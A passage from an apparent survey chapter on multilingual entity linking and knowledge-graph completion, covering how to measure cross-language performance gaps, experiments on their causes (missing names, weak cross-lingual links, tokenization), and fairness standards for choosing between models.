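Parallel items ask about the same entities or facts in every language. They are better than separate samples, but translation can change how hard an item is. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, measured this for about 100 generative models on translated school mathematics problems in 11 languages and multiple-choice questions in seven. They used a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability $\theta_i$ and each item a difficulty $b_j$:

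$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers item } j \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

They fitted the equation separately in each language and compared the resulting rankings of items by difficulty. On the mathematics problems, Kendall's W was 0.54. The rank correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu, and Swahili was an outlier on both benchmarks. On average, a problem's rank among the 250 had a standard deviation of 48.5 places across languages. The order of science questions varied less between languages than the order of business or humanities questions.

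Dhar and colleagues then looked for the items responsible for the instability. They used the quarter of items whose rank varied least to put English and the other language on one scale of difficulty, then tested whether each remaining item was still easier or harder after translation. They traced the instability to particular items rather than whole languages, so a tester can remove or correct those items. The method needs answers from many models, so a study of three or four encoders can't use it. A bilingual speaker can still check the items that most systems get right in one language and wrong in another.

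An entity in a parallel item may also be more common in one language's text than in another's. A Finnish athlete may appear often in Finnish text and hardly ever in Korean. Such items should stay in a test of how the model handles the same facts across languages. To measure how it handles what people write about in each language, testers should use local items and match the frequency groups.

Test sets can be matched after the test by giving each group of entities the same weight in every language. Suppose a linker gets 90 percent of common entities and 40 percent of rare ones right in both languages. If rare entities make up 10 percent of the items in one language and 40 percent in the other, the scores are 85 and 70. With rare entities weighted at 25 percent in both, each language scores 77.5 and the gap disappears. The method needs enough items in every group, which often requires a larger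 test to include enough rare entities.

Each language's candidate set should contain the same number of entities, or the tester should also report a chance-adjusted mean rank. Equal size is not enough if the candidates' names are all in one language.

By these standards, XL-BEL is only partly comparable across languages. All ten tests share one candidate set, but its names are mostly English, the items are not parallel, and nobody has matched the tests for concept frequency. The 48.7-point gap therefore reflects both the encoder's weakness and differences between the tests. The drop in the large model's gap, from 67.5 to 43.6 points, is more reliable because the items in each language stayed the same.

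When scores are not comparable across languages, testers can still compare systems within each language. They can report each score beside that of a simple baseline on the same items, such as a string match or the alias table that Botha and colleagues used. On Mewsli-9, their linker beat the alias table by 8 points in English and 9 in Tamil. These gains are more informative than the linker's raw scores of 87 and 88. Even a large gain does not prove equal quality across languages, because the baseline may also work better in some languages than in others.

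### A reporting checklist

- Give the score in every language, with the number of items and candidates.
- State which resource each language lacks, and by which count.
- Report the English score, the mean of the other languages, the difference and the ratio together. State whether any average includes English.
- If you use the Gini coefficient, give the mean next to it and say how you treated missing languages.
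- If you fit a regression, list the languages, show the intervals and repeat the fit without English.
- Give a confidence interval for each score and each gap, and use the paired formula where the items are the same.
- For trained models, report several runs and choose checkpoints on separate data.
- Say whether the items are parallel, whether the candidate sets match and how common the entities are. If the tests differ, give results within each language against a baseline and don't present the difference as a gap in the model.

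## Finding out what causes a gap

To find out which missing resource causes a gap, a tester can give an encoder one such resource, rerun the test and see which languages improve.

A gain after training on a resource is weak evidence that lacking the resource caused the gap, because almost any further training can improve a released model. Calibration on common English words, for example, improved results on XL-BEL. The experiment therefore needs a control that gets similar training without the resource. It should also compare gains across languages. If a lack of medical names holds Thai back, supplying names should help Thai more than it helps a language that already has them.

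### Missing medical names

Most UMLS names are English, and none are Thai. Liu and colleagues taught encoders the names in UMLS with a method called self-alignment pretraining (SAP). It works through the names in batches of 512:

1. A program forms triplets from the batch. Each has an anchor such as "vaccination", another name for the same concept such as "vacunación", and a name for a different concept such as "bone fracture".
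2. It keeps only the hard triplets. If $a$ is the anchor, $p$ the synonym and $n$ the other name, a triplet stays if $\lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert + \lambda \ge \lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert$, with $\lambda = 0.2$. Where the wrong name is already well beyond the synonym, the model has nothing to learn.
3. It adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i}\left[\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(1+\sum_{n\in\mathcal{N}_i}e^{\alpha(S_{in}-\epsilon)}\Big)+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(1+\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}_i}e^{-\beta(S_{ip}-\epsilon)}\Big)\right].$$

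Here $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of names in the batch, $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of names $i$ and $j$, $\mathcal{P}_i$ holds the synonyms of name $i$ from the hard triplets, and $\mathcal{N}_i$ holds the names of other concepts. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ are 2, 50 and 1. The loss falls when synonyms move together and names of different concepts move apart. It does not depend on the language of a name, so it pulls "vaccination" and "予防接種" together as strongly as two English synonyms.

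Liu and colleagues varied the names they supplied. In some runs they continued training on general translation pairs, taken from a bilingual word list and the titles of matching Wikipedia articles, and treated each pair as two names for one concept. The table shows P@1 on XL-BEL for XLM-R base, with the calibrated scores from Zhou and colleagues as a rough control.

| Further training of XLM-R base | Thai | Korean |
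|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Calibration on common English words | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| English UMLS names | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| English UMLS names, then translations | 26.2 | 16.1 |
| UMLS names in all languages | 20.6 | 16.7 |
| UMLS names in all languages, then translations | 30.9 | 24.4 |

Training on names from about twenty other languages raised the Thai score from 11.5 to 20.6, although none of the names were Thai. The encoder probably became better at placing translations close together in general, and Thai benefited because XLM-R already connected it to the other languages. Adding translations to the English names raised the score even more, so the low Thai score was at least partly due to a weak connection to English, not only a lack of medical vocabulary.

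The translations may also have contained some of the answers. The title pairs and the test mentions both come from Wikipedia, so the pairs probably include the Thai titles of many articles that the mentions link to. The word list, which is less exposed to this problem, raised the score from 20.6 to 25.9 by itself, about half of the total gain. A tester could check for leaked answers by removing the title pairs for every tested concept.

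In Spanish, which has 1.6 million names in UMLS, the same translations lowered the score from 56.4 to 51.4. This contrast is further evidence that missing links to English were part of the problem in Thai and Korean.

A second experiment on Korean shows why a tester should supply resources in combination. XLM-R scored 2.4 percent with Korean names alone, 4.5 percent with English names alone, and 15.8 percent with both. Most of the candidates are in English, so a model that has learned only which Korean names are synonyms still can't find the right entry. Testing only the Korean names would have wrongly suggested that a lack of Korean medical names was not holding the model back.

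### mBERT in Thai

mBERT gained almost nothing in Thai from the same training. It reached 3.1 percent with English names, 2.8 with all names and 5.2 with translations as well. That was to be expected of the uncased release, which does not cover Thai. According to ThAIKeras' *BERT-th*, a project that trained a Thai-only BERT, Google left the language out because of difficulties in splitting its text into words.

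The Thai-only BERT in Liu and colleagues' comparison did no better, with 0.6 percent after training on all the UMLS names. It had learned Thai, but the UMLS names included none in Thai, so it had no way to connect Thai with English. XLM-R, the only one of the three models to gain much, had learned both languages before the medical training. This suggests that SAP strengthens existing connections between languages but can't create them where none exist, though the comparison isn't conclusive because the models also differ in other ways.

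### Weak links between languages

Entity alignment tests those connections without any medical vocabulary. The model gets an entity's name in one language, usually English, and has to find the same entity in another language's list. Hou and colleagues trained encoders on English-German and English-French pairs from the WK3L benchmark, then tested them on German, French and 18 languages that had no pairs in this training (zero-shot). mBERT's Hits@1 was 83.6 percent in German and French and averaged 31.8 percent in the zero-shot languages.

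mBERT's zero-shot scores varied by script, which the average obscures. It scored between 36 and 42 percent in all 13 languages in Latin script, but 19.2 percent in Russian and between 8.9 and 10.2 percent in Arabic, Persian, Chinese and Japanese. Hungarian, which is unrelated to English, was only four points behind Spanish, so much of the success in Latin-script languages probably came from names spelled the same as in English.

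The drop from the trained languages is harder to interpret. Hou and colleagues state that alignment used the same settings as completion, except that it made only one pass over the data. Those settings would include the suspiciously low learning rate. If the stated rate is right, training could hardly have put French 46 points ahead of Spanish, and the difference would have to come from the tests. The French and German items belong to the original WK3L, while the others come from the team's own extension. If the rate is a misprint, the training pairs are a plausible cause. Testing the encoder before training would show which explanation is right.

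### Adapters that add links and facts

To strengthen the links, Hou and colleagues inserted adapters, small layers that sit between the existing layers of an encoder. While an adapter trains, the encoder's own weights stay fixed, so the encoder can't lose what it already knows. An adapter compresses a token's vector $\mathbf{h}$ to fewer numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, and expands the result to its original size:

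$$A(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{up}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{down}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{up}}.$$

They trained four adapters for each encoder, each on a different kind of data:

- names of the same entity in different languages, from Wikidata (1.55 million entities)
- facts from Wikidata (9.42 million triples), with the names sometimes in different languages
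- sentences from Wikipedia that contain an entity's name, paired with its name in another language
- English sentences that state a fact, with the object hidden

In each case the training pulls together two vectors that should match, such as those for "Zurich" and "Zurigo". Another layer then learns how much weight to give each adapter for the task. The adapters and this layer add about 0.5 percent to the encoder's parameters. The final stage trains everything, including the encoder, on the task.

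The table gives mBERT's average Hits@1, grouped by script. The alignment figures cover the 18 zero-shot languages, and the completion figures cover the 20 languages of the extended DBP-5L test other than Esperanto and Volapük.

| mBERT | Alignment, Latin script | Alignment, other scripts | Completion, Latin script | Completion, other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adapters | 39.6 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 6.7 |
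| With adapters | 81.9 | 66.3 | 18.3 | 6.4 |

Arabic alignment rose from 8.9 to 68.6 percent. With XLM-R large, it rose from 0.9 to 81.8 percent, and that model's average in the zero-shot languages (90.8) rose slightly above its average in German and French (90.2).

These languages were zero-shot only in the last stage of training. The adapters had trained on names in 84 languages, including Arabic, and Hou and colleagues describe no step that removed the test pairs from that data, so some of the gain could be memorised names. Volapük and Esperanto are a better check because the adapters never trained on them. The gains there were just as large, which memorised pairs can't explain. Volapük went from 50.5 to 91.7 percent with mBERT, and Esperanto from 28.9 to 89.8 percent with XLM-R large. However, both languages use the Latin script, so these results provide little evidence about a new language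 in its own script.

On completion, however, the adapters raised mBERT's scores in every Latin-script language but lowered them in Greek, Japanese and Chinese, so the gap between scripts grew from 7.7 to 12.0 points. mBERT completed fewer Chinese triples even though it now had much stronger links between Chinese and English names and millions of extra facts. Weak links between names are a convincing cause of the alignment gap but evidently not the main cause of the completion gap in this test. XLM-R large did improve in Japanese, from 2.4 to 4.7 percent, and in Greek, from 5.0 to 9.3 percent, so the result depends partly on the encoder.

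As a control, Hou and colleagues trained a single large adapter on the same mixture of data, with about as many parameters as all the separate adapters combined. It did worse than the separate adapters on both tasks. Among the individual adapters, those trained on facts helped completion more, and those trained on pairs of names helped alignment more. The kind of data therefore mattered, not just the added parameters.

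### Missing facts

A small knowledge graph gives a model few facts to learn from. Zhou and colleagues addressed this with Prix-LM, made by further training XLM-R base on DBpedia in 87 languages. The data consists of 52 million monolingual triples and 142 million cross-lingual links such as London–Londres.

Both kinds of data take the same form, a subject and relation with markers for their roles, from which the model learns to produce the object one token at a time. For a cross-lingual link, a pair of language codes, such as the codes for English and Spanish, replaces the relation. XLM-R normally reads text in both directions, so a mask hides the object's later tokens while the model predicts each one. During testing, a beam search keeps the 50 most promising partial names at each step and drops any that can't become the name of a known entity. This avoids scoring each of the 2 million English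 candidates.

The team also trained a separate version of the model for each test language, using only that language's triples, for as many rounds as the full model. For testing, the team hid a random 10 percent of the triples in nine languages.

| Language | Triples (thousands) | RotatE | One-language version | All-language version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 66 | 21.5 | 16.1 | 25.8 |
| Turkish | 528 | 26.2 | 37.6 | 41.8 |
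| Hungarian | 535 | 29.8 | 32.6 | 35.1 |
| German | 618 | 17.5 | 17.8 | 20.8 |
| Finnish | 634 | 19.8 | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| Japanese | 1,159 | 15.8 | 19.7 | 20.6 |
| Italian | 1,543 | 17.3 | 17.9 | 22.7 |
| French | 1,912 | 23.0 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| English | 7,256 | 19.7 | 25.5 | 27.3 |

Estonian gained 9.7 points of Hits@1, twice as much as any other language. Its graph has an eighth as many triples as the next smallest, and the model trained only on Estonian had scored below RotatE, a method that doesn't use names. This is good evidence that a shortage of facts was limiting the Estonian scores. Above half a million triples, graph size no longer predicts the gain, which was 4.8 points in Italian and 0.9 in Japanese.

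The comparison doesn't show which part of the extra data helped, because the all-language version added foreign facts and cross-lingual links together. A version with the facts but not the links would separate their effects. Since the test triples are a random sample, the English or Finnish training data may also contain the same fact as an Estonian test triple. An editor of the Estonian DBpedia would want that fact copied, but copying it is easier than inferring a fact that no edition records.

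Prix-LM can also handle entities that appear in none of its training triples, for which RotatE has no usable vector. It averaged 20.3 percent on triples with an unseen subject or object.

### What facts do for linking

Training on facts also changed scores on XL-BEL. English fell from 75.4 percent in the one-language version to 71.9 in the all-language version, while the other nine languages rose from 13.5 to 21.5 on average. The gap shrank by 11.5 points, but 3.5 of those came from the drop in English, which the size of the gap alone would not show. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model traded some of its English knowledge for gains in the other languages.

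The English-only version scored exactly the same as XLM-R without any facts, so facts alone did not improve English linking. The all-language version raised the linking score from 2.1 to 13.1 percent in Telugu, but only from 4.0 to 7.6 percent in Lao, slightly below mBERT's 8.0 percent.

Prix-LM's gain over XLM-R on fill-in-the-blank questions may come as much from practice at retrieving facts as from new knowledge. Prix-LM scored 18.1 percent on average against XLM-R's 12.5, with the biggest gains in Finnish (5.6 to 16.1) and French (7.6 to 17.8). Its scores peaked after about 20,000 training steps and then declined, while entity linking improved for at least 100,000 steps and knowledge-graph completion was still improving at 200,000. Zhou and colleagues suspect that early training helps the model retrieve facts XLM-R had already learned, and that longer training damages its ability to process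 ordinary sentences. If so, part of the original gap came from XLM-R failing to retrieve facts it had learned. One could test this by training on facts about unrelated entities and checking whether scores on the same questions improve.

They chose a different stopping point for each task, which means that no single model produced all of these scores.

### Missing names in the knowledge base

A gap sometimes comes from missing data in the knowledge base rather than from the encoder. *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Conia, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured, for each of nine languages besides English, how many Wikidata entities with an English name also have a name in that language. It counted only entities whose Wikipedia pages had at least 100 views in a year. Among the less popular half of these entities, fewer than 15 percent had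 a Japanese or Chinese name.

Many of the names that do exist in Wikidata are wrong. Human graders checked the names of 1,000 popular entities in each of ten languages. They rejected 20 percent of the names overall, 10 percent of the English ones and 32 percent of the Chinese ones. The Spanish entry for the footballer Olivier Giroud, for example, called him "Oliver". If an encoder fails to match a misspelled or outdated name, its score drops even though the mistake is in Wikidata.

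To supply missing names, Conia and colleagues built M-NTA, a system that combines machine translation, web search and a large language model. It first puts a name into a short sentence based on the entity's description, so that Apple the company isn't translated as the fruit. It then translates that sentence from every available language and extracts the name from each result. It keeps a name only if at least two other sources produced the same one. On a test of supplying names, M-NTA reached an F1 of 43.2 in Arabic, compared with 29.9 for GPT-4 alone, and 35.2 in Japanese, compared with 33.7.

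Better names and descriptions led to small but consistent improvements in both entity tasks:

| | French | Italian | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity linking with mGENRE, F1 | 73.4 → 74.1 | 56.8 → 58.2 | not tested | 65.8 → 66.2 | 52.8 → 55.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Completion on DBP-5L, MRR | 64.4 → 66.0 | not tested | 64.6 → 66.3 | not tested | not tested | 62.8 → 64.2 | 47.4 → 47.5 |

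Chinese gained most in linking, as expected from its poor coverage. The gains in completion cannot be attributed to names alone, because the system also received new descriptions, which Conia and colleagues think contributed more.

These gains of one or two points are far smaller than the gain Mustafa and colleagues got by switching to a German candidate list. This is probably because the UMLS list had almost no German names to match, while Wikidata already names many popular entities in the languages Conia and colleagues tested. The gain could be much larger in a language with few names of any kind, such as Lao, but they didn't test one.

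### Too little training text

Wu and Dredze tested a popular explanation for mBERT's poor results in small languages: that large languages crowd them out. They trained separate BERT models from scratch on the Wikipedias of Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba, which range from about 10 MB to under 180 MB. They tried two network sizes and different vocabularies so that a poor choice of settings would not determine the result.

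The single-language models did worse than mBERT at recognising names, tagging parts of speech and parsing sentences. A model trained on a small language together with a closely related one beat the single-language model but still trailed mBERT. Sharing a model with other languages therefore helped these four. The gain from adding a second language is stronger evidence of this than the comparison with mBERT, because the one- and two-language models had the same training procedure and mBERT had a different one.

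mBERT's vocabulary doesn't seem to underrepresent these languages either, since between 25 and 50 percent of its word pieces occur in their text. Wu and Dredze conclude that BERT's training method needs more text than these Wikipedias contain, and recommend collecting more text or finding methods that learn from less.

That conclusion rests on eliminating other explanations, because the researchers did not vary the amount of text within one language. A direct experiment would take a language with plenty of text, such as Finnish, and train several copies of an encoder on smaller and smaller samples of it. Script, grammar and test items would stay the same. If the number of labelled examples also stayed fixed, any drop in performance would come from the smaller amount of text.

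### Names split into too many pieces

A tokenizer can put a language at a disadvantage before the encoder processes any text. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in the training text into a new piece. If "th" occurs a million times in that text and the most common Lao pair occurs a thousand times, "th" is merged first. When the vocabulary is full, most English words are single pieces, while Lao words are still split into several.

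*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) changes the rule for choosing a merge. At each step, the algorithm uses sentences translated into all the languages to find the language whose text is currently least compressed, then merges that language's most frequent pair. Across 30 languages, the Gini coefficient of token counts for the same sentences fell from 0.064 to 0.007, while overall compression hardly changed.

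Foroutan and colleagues trained generative models with 3 billion parameters, tested them in 22 languages on tasks such as reading comprehension, and found little change in accuracy. A version of the new method that makes half its merges in the ordinary way scored higher than the standard tokenizer in 14 languages and lower in 6, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. Uneven splitting might therefore cost users money without reducing accuracy. However, the models scored close to chance in several languages. In Bengali the standard model scored 24.95 percent, where guessing would give 25, so a benefit from a better tokenizer would have been hard to detect.

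In *MoTo*, Altıntaş and Raffel (2026) found clearer gains from giving each of 21 languages its own tokenizer. Each tokenizer has 8,000 pieces, and these merge into one vocabulary of about 120,000, in which languages share the pieces they have in common. A program sends each text to the tokenizer for its language. The researchers trained billion-parameter models on the same data with the same computing budget, changing only the tokenizer. The MoTo model beat the one with Llama 3's tokenizer in 18 of the 21 languages and matched it on English reasoning tests. Persian, Chinese, Japanese, Turkish and Vietnamese gained most.

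Part of that gain doesn't require separate tokenizers, because single tokenizers trained on the same mixture of languages as the model also beat Llama's in most languages. Altıntaş and Raffel trained only one model per setting, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Their best control is a small addition experiment, with the numbers written as words in all 21 languages. Every language has the same sums, so differences in content can't affect the comparison. Separate tokenizers did best on average, and jointly trained ones fell far behind in languages such as Hungarian and Italian, which build long compound number words. The advantage disappeared when the program picked a tokenizer at random for each input, so it depended on matching the tokenizer to the language, not on having more subword pieces to choose from.

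Neither study tested entity linking or knowledge-graph completion, and both trained generative models rather than encoders. Splitting may affect names more than ordinary words, since many names are rare and a tokenizer is likely to break them up. Testing this would require training two encoders on the same text with different tokenizers and comparing them on the same mentions and candidates.

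## Judging whether a gap is unfair

Judging a performance gap unfair requires a standard as well as a measurement. Suppose a linker finds the right entry for 59 percent of Spanish names and 5 percent of Thai ones. A tester can confirm that the gap is real by checking the items, the candidate set and the margin of error. Those checks don't determine how large a gap is acceptable, or whether developers should give up some accuracy in Spanish to improve Thai.

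*Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (2023) separates representational harm, where a system misrepresents a group, from allocational harm, where it distributes benefits unequally. It also treats weaker performance in low-resource languages as a fairness problem. A low linking score is closer to allocational harm, since speakers get less out of the same system, while a knowledge base that omits a community's people and places is closer to representational harm.

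### Four standards for choosing a model

The choice between two models is easy if one is at least as good in every language. When neither is, most papers pick the one with the higher average and don't explain why, according to Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*. They compare the average with other standards from economics and ethics. Adding a weighting by speakers gives four:

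- **Highest average:** every language counts equally, and a gain in one can make up for a loss in another.
- **Best worst language:** the better model is the one whose lowest score is higher. Choudhury and Deshpande take this from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare.
- **Smallest spread:** the better model is the one with the most equal scores.
- **Highest speaker-weighted average:** a language counts in proportion to the number of people who speak it.

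XL-BEL is a real case where these standards conflict. Liu and colleagues trained mBERT and XLM-R base on all the UMLS names, then on both sets of translation pairs. The table gives the resulting P@1 and rounded speaker numbers, including second-language speakers.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | mBERT | XLM-R base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 550 | 59.2 | 51.4 |
| Turkish | 90 | 57.2 | 42.2 |
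| Russian | 250 | 41.6 | 36.4 |
| German | 130 | 35.3 | 31.3 |
| Finnish | 6 | 30.5 | 22.8 |
| Chinese | 1,200 | 24.6 | 21.1 |
| Japanese | 125 | 24.3 | 23.2 |
| Korean | 80 | 19.8 | 24.4 |
| Thai | 70 | 5.2 | 30.9 |

| Standard | mBERT | XLM-R base | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 33.1 | 31.5 | mBERT |
| Worst language | 5.2 (Thai) | 21.1 (Chinese) | XLM-R |
| Best minus worst language | 54.0 | 30.3 | XLM-R |
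| Speaker-weighted average | 34.9 | 31.1 | mBERT |

mBERT is ahead in seven of the nine languages, but its Thai score is very low. Liu and colleagues give no English scores for this stage of training, so the spread here covers only the other nine languages.

### Checking the outlier

Choudhury and Deshpande advise looking at outliers before applying any standard. Thai is an obvious outlier, since Liu and colleagues' release of mBERT had no Thai in its training data. An unreliable test would justify leaving a language out, but XLM-R reached 30.9 percent on the same Thai items, so the test can't be the main problem. mBERT's score is low because the model is bad at Thai, which a hospital can ignore only if it has no Thai records.

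The average and the worst-language rule disagree only because of Thai. Without Thai, mBERT's average rises to 36.6, while XLM-R's stays at 31.6. The lowest scores are then 19.8 for mBERT (Korean) and 21.1 for XLM-R (Chinese), a difference well within the margin of error. Choudhury and Deshpande break ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest and so on. The first clear difference is at the fourth-lowest score, where mBERT leads by 30.5 to 24.4, so the worst-language rule also favors mBERT.

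Which model gets more names right overall can depend on how much of the expected workload is Thai. If the other eight languages are equally common, XLM-R gets more right when Thai names exceed about 16 percent of the total.

A developer may not have to choose one encoder for all languages. Liu and colleagues trained a separate copy of each encoder on the translation pairs for each language, so anyone using these models already needs one copy per language. Using XLM-R for Korean and Thai and mBERT for the rest would give an average score of 36.4 and a lowest score of 24.3, both higher than either encoder gets alone. Those figures are slightly optimistic because the same test items are used to choose the encoders and to score them.

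### The case for the worst-language rule

One of Choudhury and Deshpande's two arguments for the rule starts from a principle about narrowing gaps. Suppose two models' scores differ in only two languages, and the second model scores higher in the weaker language and lower in the stronger one, without reversing the order of the languages. Under this principle, the second model is better. The worst-language rule is the only rule that follows when this principle is combined with a preference for models that are better in every language and with conditions such as treating all languages alike.

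Anyone who rejects the rule must therefore reject one of its premises. The principle about narrowing gaps is the easiest to doubt, because it sets no limit on how far one language's score may fall to raise another's. It would allow Spanish to fall from 59.2 to 40 percent in return for a rise in Thai from 5.2 to 6 percent.

The other argument is about uncertainty. Let $a_l$ be a model's score in language $l$ and $w_l$ the share of its future use in that language. A developer who doesn't know the shares may want the model that does best under the least favourable mix. A weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the worst language, so

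$$\max_a \min_w \sum_l w_l a_l = \max_a \min_l a_l.$$

The least favourable language mix is all Thai for mBERT, which gives 5.2, and all Chinese for XLM-R, which gives 21.1. The argument for comparing models on their least favourable mix works for a developer who releases a model to the public without knowing who will use it, but it is much weaker for a hospital that can count its records by language.

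The rule also works badly when every model fails in the worst language. On the named-entity task in XTREME, XLM-R averages 65.4 and its lowest score is 1.3. MMTE, an encoder that Google trained on translation, averages 58.3 and its lowest score is 3.9. The rule therefore selects MMTE, even though its average is seven points lower and it gains only 2.6 points in a language that neither model handles.

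The worst-language rule also depends more on comparable tests than the average does. The difference between two models' averages is the mean of their differences within each language, where both are tested on the same items. The worst-language rule may compare one model's Thai score with another's Chinese score, and XL-BEL's Thai and Chinese items aren't translations of each other. The conclusion holds here anyway because the gap between the two encoders in Thai is so large, at 25.7 points.

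### Weighting by speakers

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, put equal weighting and speaker weighting on one scale. If $n_l$ is the number of speakers of language $l$, the demand for a technology in that language is

$$d_l^{(\tau)} = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l'} n_{l'}^{\tau}},$$

and the overall benefit is

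$$M_\tau = \sum_l d_l^{(\tau)} u_l,$$

where $u_l$ is the model's score divided by the best possible score. With $\tau=0$ all languages count the same, and with $\tau=1$ all speakers do. Values in between are compromises.

On the XL-BEL scores, mBERT leads XLM-R by 1.6 points at $\tau=0$, 2.8 at $\tau=0.5$ and almost 4 at $\tau=1$. Thai's weight falls from a ninth of the total at $\tau=0$ to less than 3 percent at $\tau=1$, where Chinese alone has nearly half.

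The exponent $\tau$ has a greater effect on which language to improve next. Achieving perfect performance on a language would raise $M_\tau$ by $d_l^{(\tau)}(1-u_l)$. For mBERT, Thai offers the largest gain when languages count equally, but Chinese overtakes it once $\tau$ exceeds about 0.08. In Blasi and colleagues' results for other tasks, weighting by speakers puts languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish first, while weighting languages equally adds very small ones, such as North Sami and Warlpiri, to the priorities. An intermediate weighting favours languages that are both populous and badly served, such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba.

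Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that the same score may not benefit all users equally, and that usefulness may not increase linearly with the score. An entity linker that is right 5 percent of the time is probably useless to a hospital, so going from 5 to 10 percent may matter less than going from 75 to 80.

Counting speakers also treats everyone who speaks a language as one group. Blasi and colleagues found that speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania benefited about 10 percent less from question answering from speech than speakers in Kenya. To examine such differences between groups, Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard built parallel fill-in-the-blank items in four languages in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair across Languages?* XL-BEL has no information about who wrote its sentences, so it can't be used to measure these differences.

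### Gaps that someone could have avoided

Some people judge a gap by its cause. Choudhury and Deshpande describe the view that unequal scores are acceptable if they result from the work put into each language, such as collecting labelled data, but not if they result from luck, such as a language's resemblance to English.

By that standard, the gap between Turkish and Japanese on XL-BEL is hard to justify. UMLS has more than six times as many Japanese names as Turkish ones, yet mBERT scores 57.2 in Turkish and 24.3 in Japanese. Turkish probably scores higher because of its spelling, which counts as luck under the same standard.

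But the amount of work also depends partly on luck. Nobody had put Thai names into UMLS, and Thai speakers had little control over that. If we excused gaps wherever data is scarce, we would excuse most of the gaps in low-resource languages.

### Linking to English Wikipedia only

Botha and colleagues criticize the common research practice of linking mentions in any language to English Wikipedia, and they call the resulting limits "artificial and inequitable". The limits are artificial because a shorter list of entities makes mentions less ambiguous. Other researchers at the time chose among roughly 6 million English pages, while Botha and colleagues' list has almost 20 million entries. Companies also often need knowledge bases much larger than English Wikipedia.

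Limiting entity linking to entities with an English Wikipedia page is unfair because the entities left out often belong to places that already get little attention. The limit also causes errors in English text. For example, one English news article in Mewsli-9 mentions *Noră pentru mama*, a Romanian reality show that had no English page.

The usual defence of linking all text to one knowledge base in one language is practical. Many languages may never have a knowledge base of their own, and text in them still needs linking. A single knowledge base is also easier to maintain and search. The best system that Pengpun and colleagues tested in 2026 searches only English Wikipedia and averages 87.9 percent over the five languages of MERLIN. That result is weak evidence that English Wikipedia is enough, because MERLIN includes only entities with an English page.

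Much of the disagreement disappears if we consider the entities' names separately from the list of entities. English names are a reasonable starting point where no others exist, and a developer can add more, as Mustafa and colleagues did for German. A list restricted to English Wikipedia is harder to defend, because even a better encoder can't link a mention to an entity that isn't on the list. Language-neutral identifiers don't solve the problem of names. Liu and colleagues describe UMLS as language-agnostic, although most of its names are English.

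The restriction doesn't always hurt low-resource languages most. On Mewsli-9, Japanese loses a far larger share of its entities than Tamil does, perhaps because the Japanese Wikipedia has more articles on local subjects. Mewsli-9 can't show how many entities have no Wikipedia page in any language, because it consists of links to Wikipedia pages.

### People and places that no knowledge base records

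A linker can have a perfect score and still be of little use if the knowledge base lacks most of the entities people mention. If a share $c$ of mentions refer to entities in the knowledge base, and the linker gets a share $a$ of those right, it links $c \times a$ of all mentions correctly. Suppose one language has 95 percent coverage and 85 percent accuracy, and another has 60 percent coverage and 95 percent accuracy. The second language's published score is 10 points higher, but only 57 percent of its speakers' mentions are linked correctly, compared with 81 percent in the first.

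Nobody knows $c$ for most languages, but an audit of Wikidata gives some idea of who is missing. In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) examined 6.5 million entries for people, downloaded on 6 August 2026. The table shows the share of these entries with a name or a description in each language.

| Language | Name | Description |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 88.1% |
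| German | 68.2% | 44.5% |
| French | 62.5% | 39.2% |
| Mandarin | 41.5% | 19.8% |
| Hindi | 18.2% | 8.4% |
| Swahili | 5.1% | 1.8% |

The Swahili share is far below the one in Hou and colleagues' count, which favoured famous entities. The English figure of exactly 100 percent is suspicious because the query may have returned only people with an English name. If so, the audit misses people whose names editors recorded only in other languages.

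The people in Wikidata also come disproportionately from rich countries. Western Europe and North America account for about 53 percent of the citizenship statements but 14 percent of the world's population. Only 2.5 percent of the birthplaces that Kronk could classify are rural, against a world baseline of 27.4 percent. Both comparisons rely on incomplete data. Just 38 percent of the entries state a citizenship, and about 508,000 people have a recorded birthplace that Kronk couldn't classify, often for lack of coordinates. Small villages may be overrepresented among those birthplaces, but even if all of them were rural, the rural share would rise only to about 24 percent, still below the baseline.

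These omissions can affect models built on the data. Karnam and Mukherjee (2025), in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, report that models that predict missing Wikidata facts have biases that separate the Global North from the Global South. Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025), in *Filling in the Blanks?*, reviewed 45 studies of what Wikidata lacks, most often about gender. They point out that few editors work across all of Wikidata and most keep to their own interests. A community with few editors is therefore likely to have few entries, however well an encoder handles its language.

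### Objections and replies

A developer can reach equality by making the model worse in English, which is a good reason not to judge fairness by the spread alone. XLM-R base as released had almost no gap because it failed in every language, and part of the narrowing in Prix-LM came from a drop in English performance. Choudhury and Deshpande similarly argue that insisting on equal accuracy can lead to a model that is worse overall.

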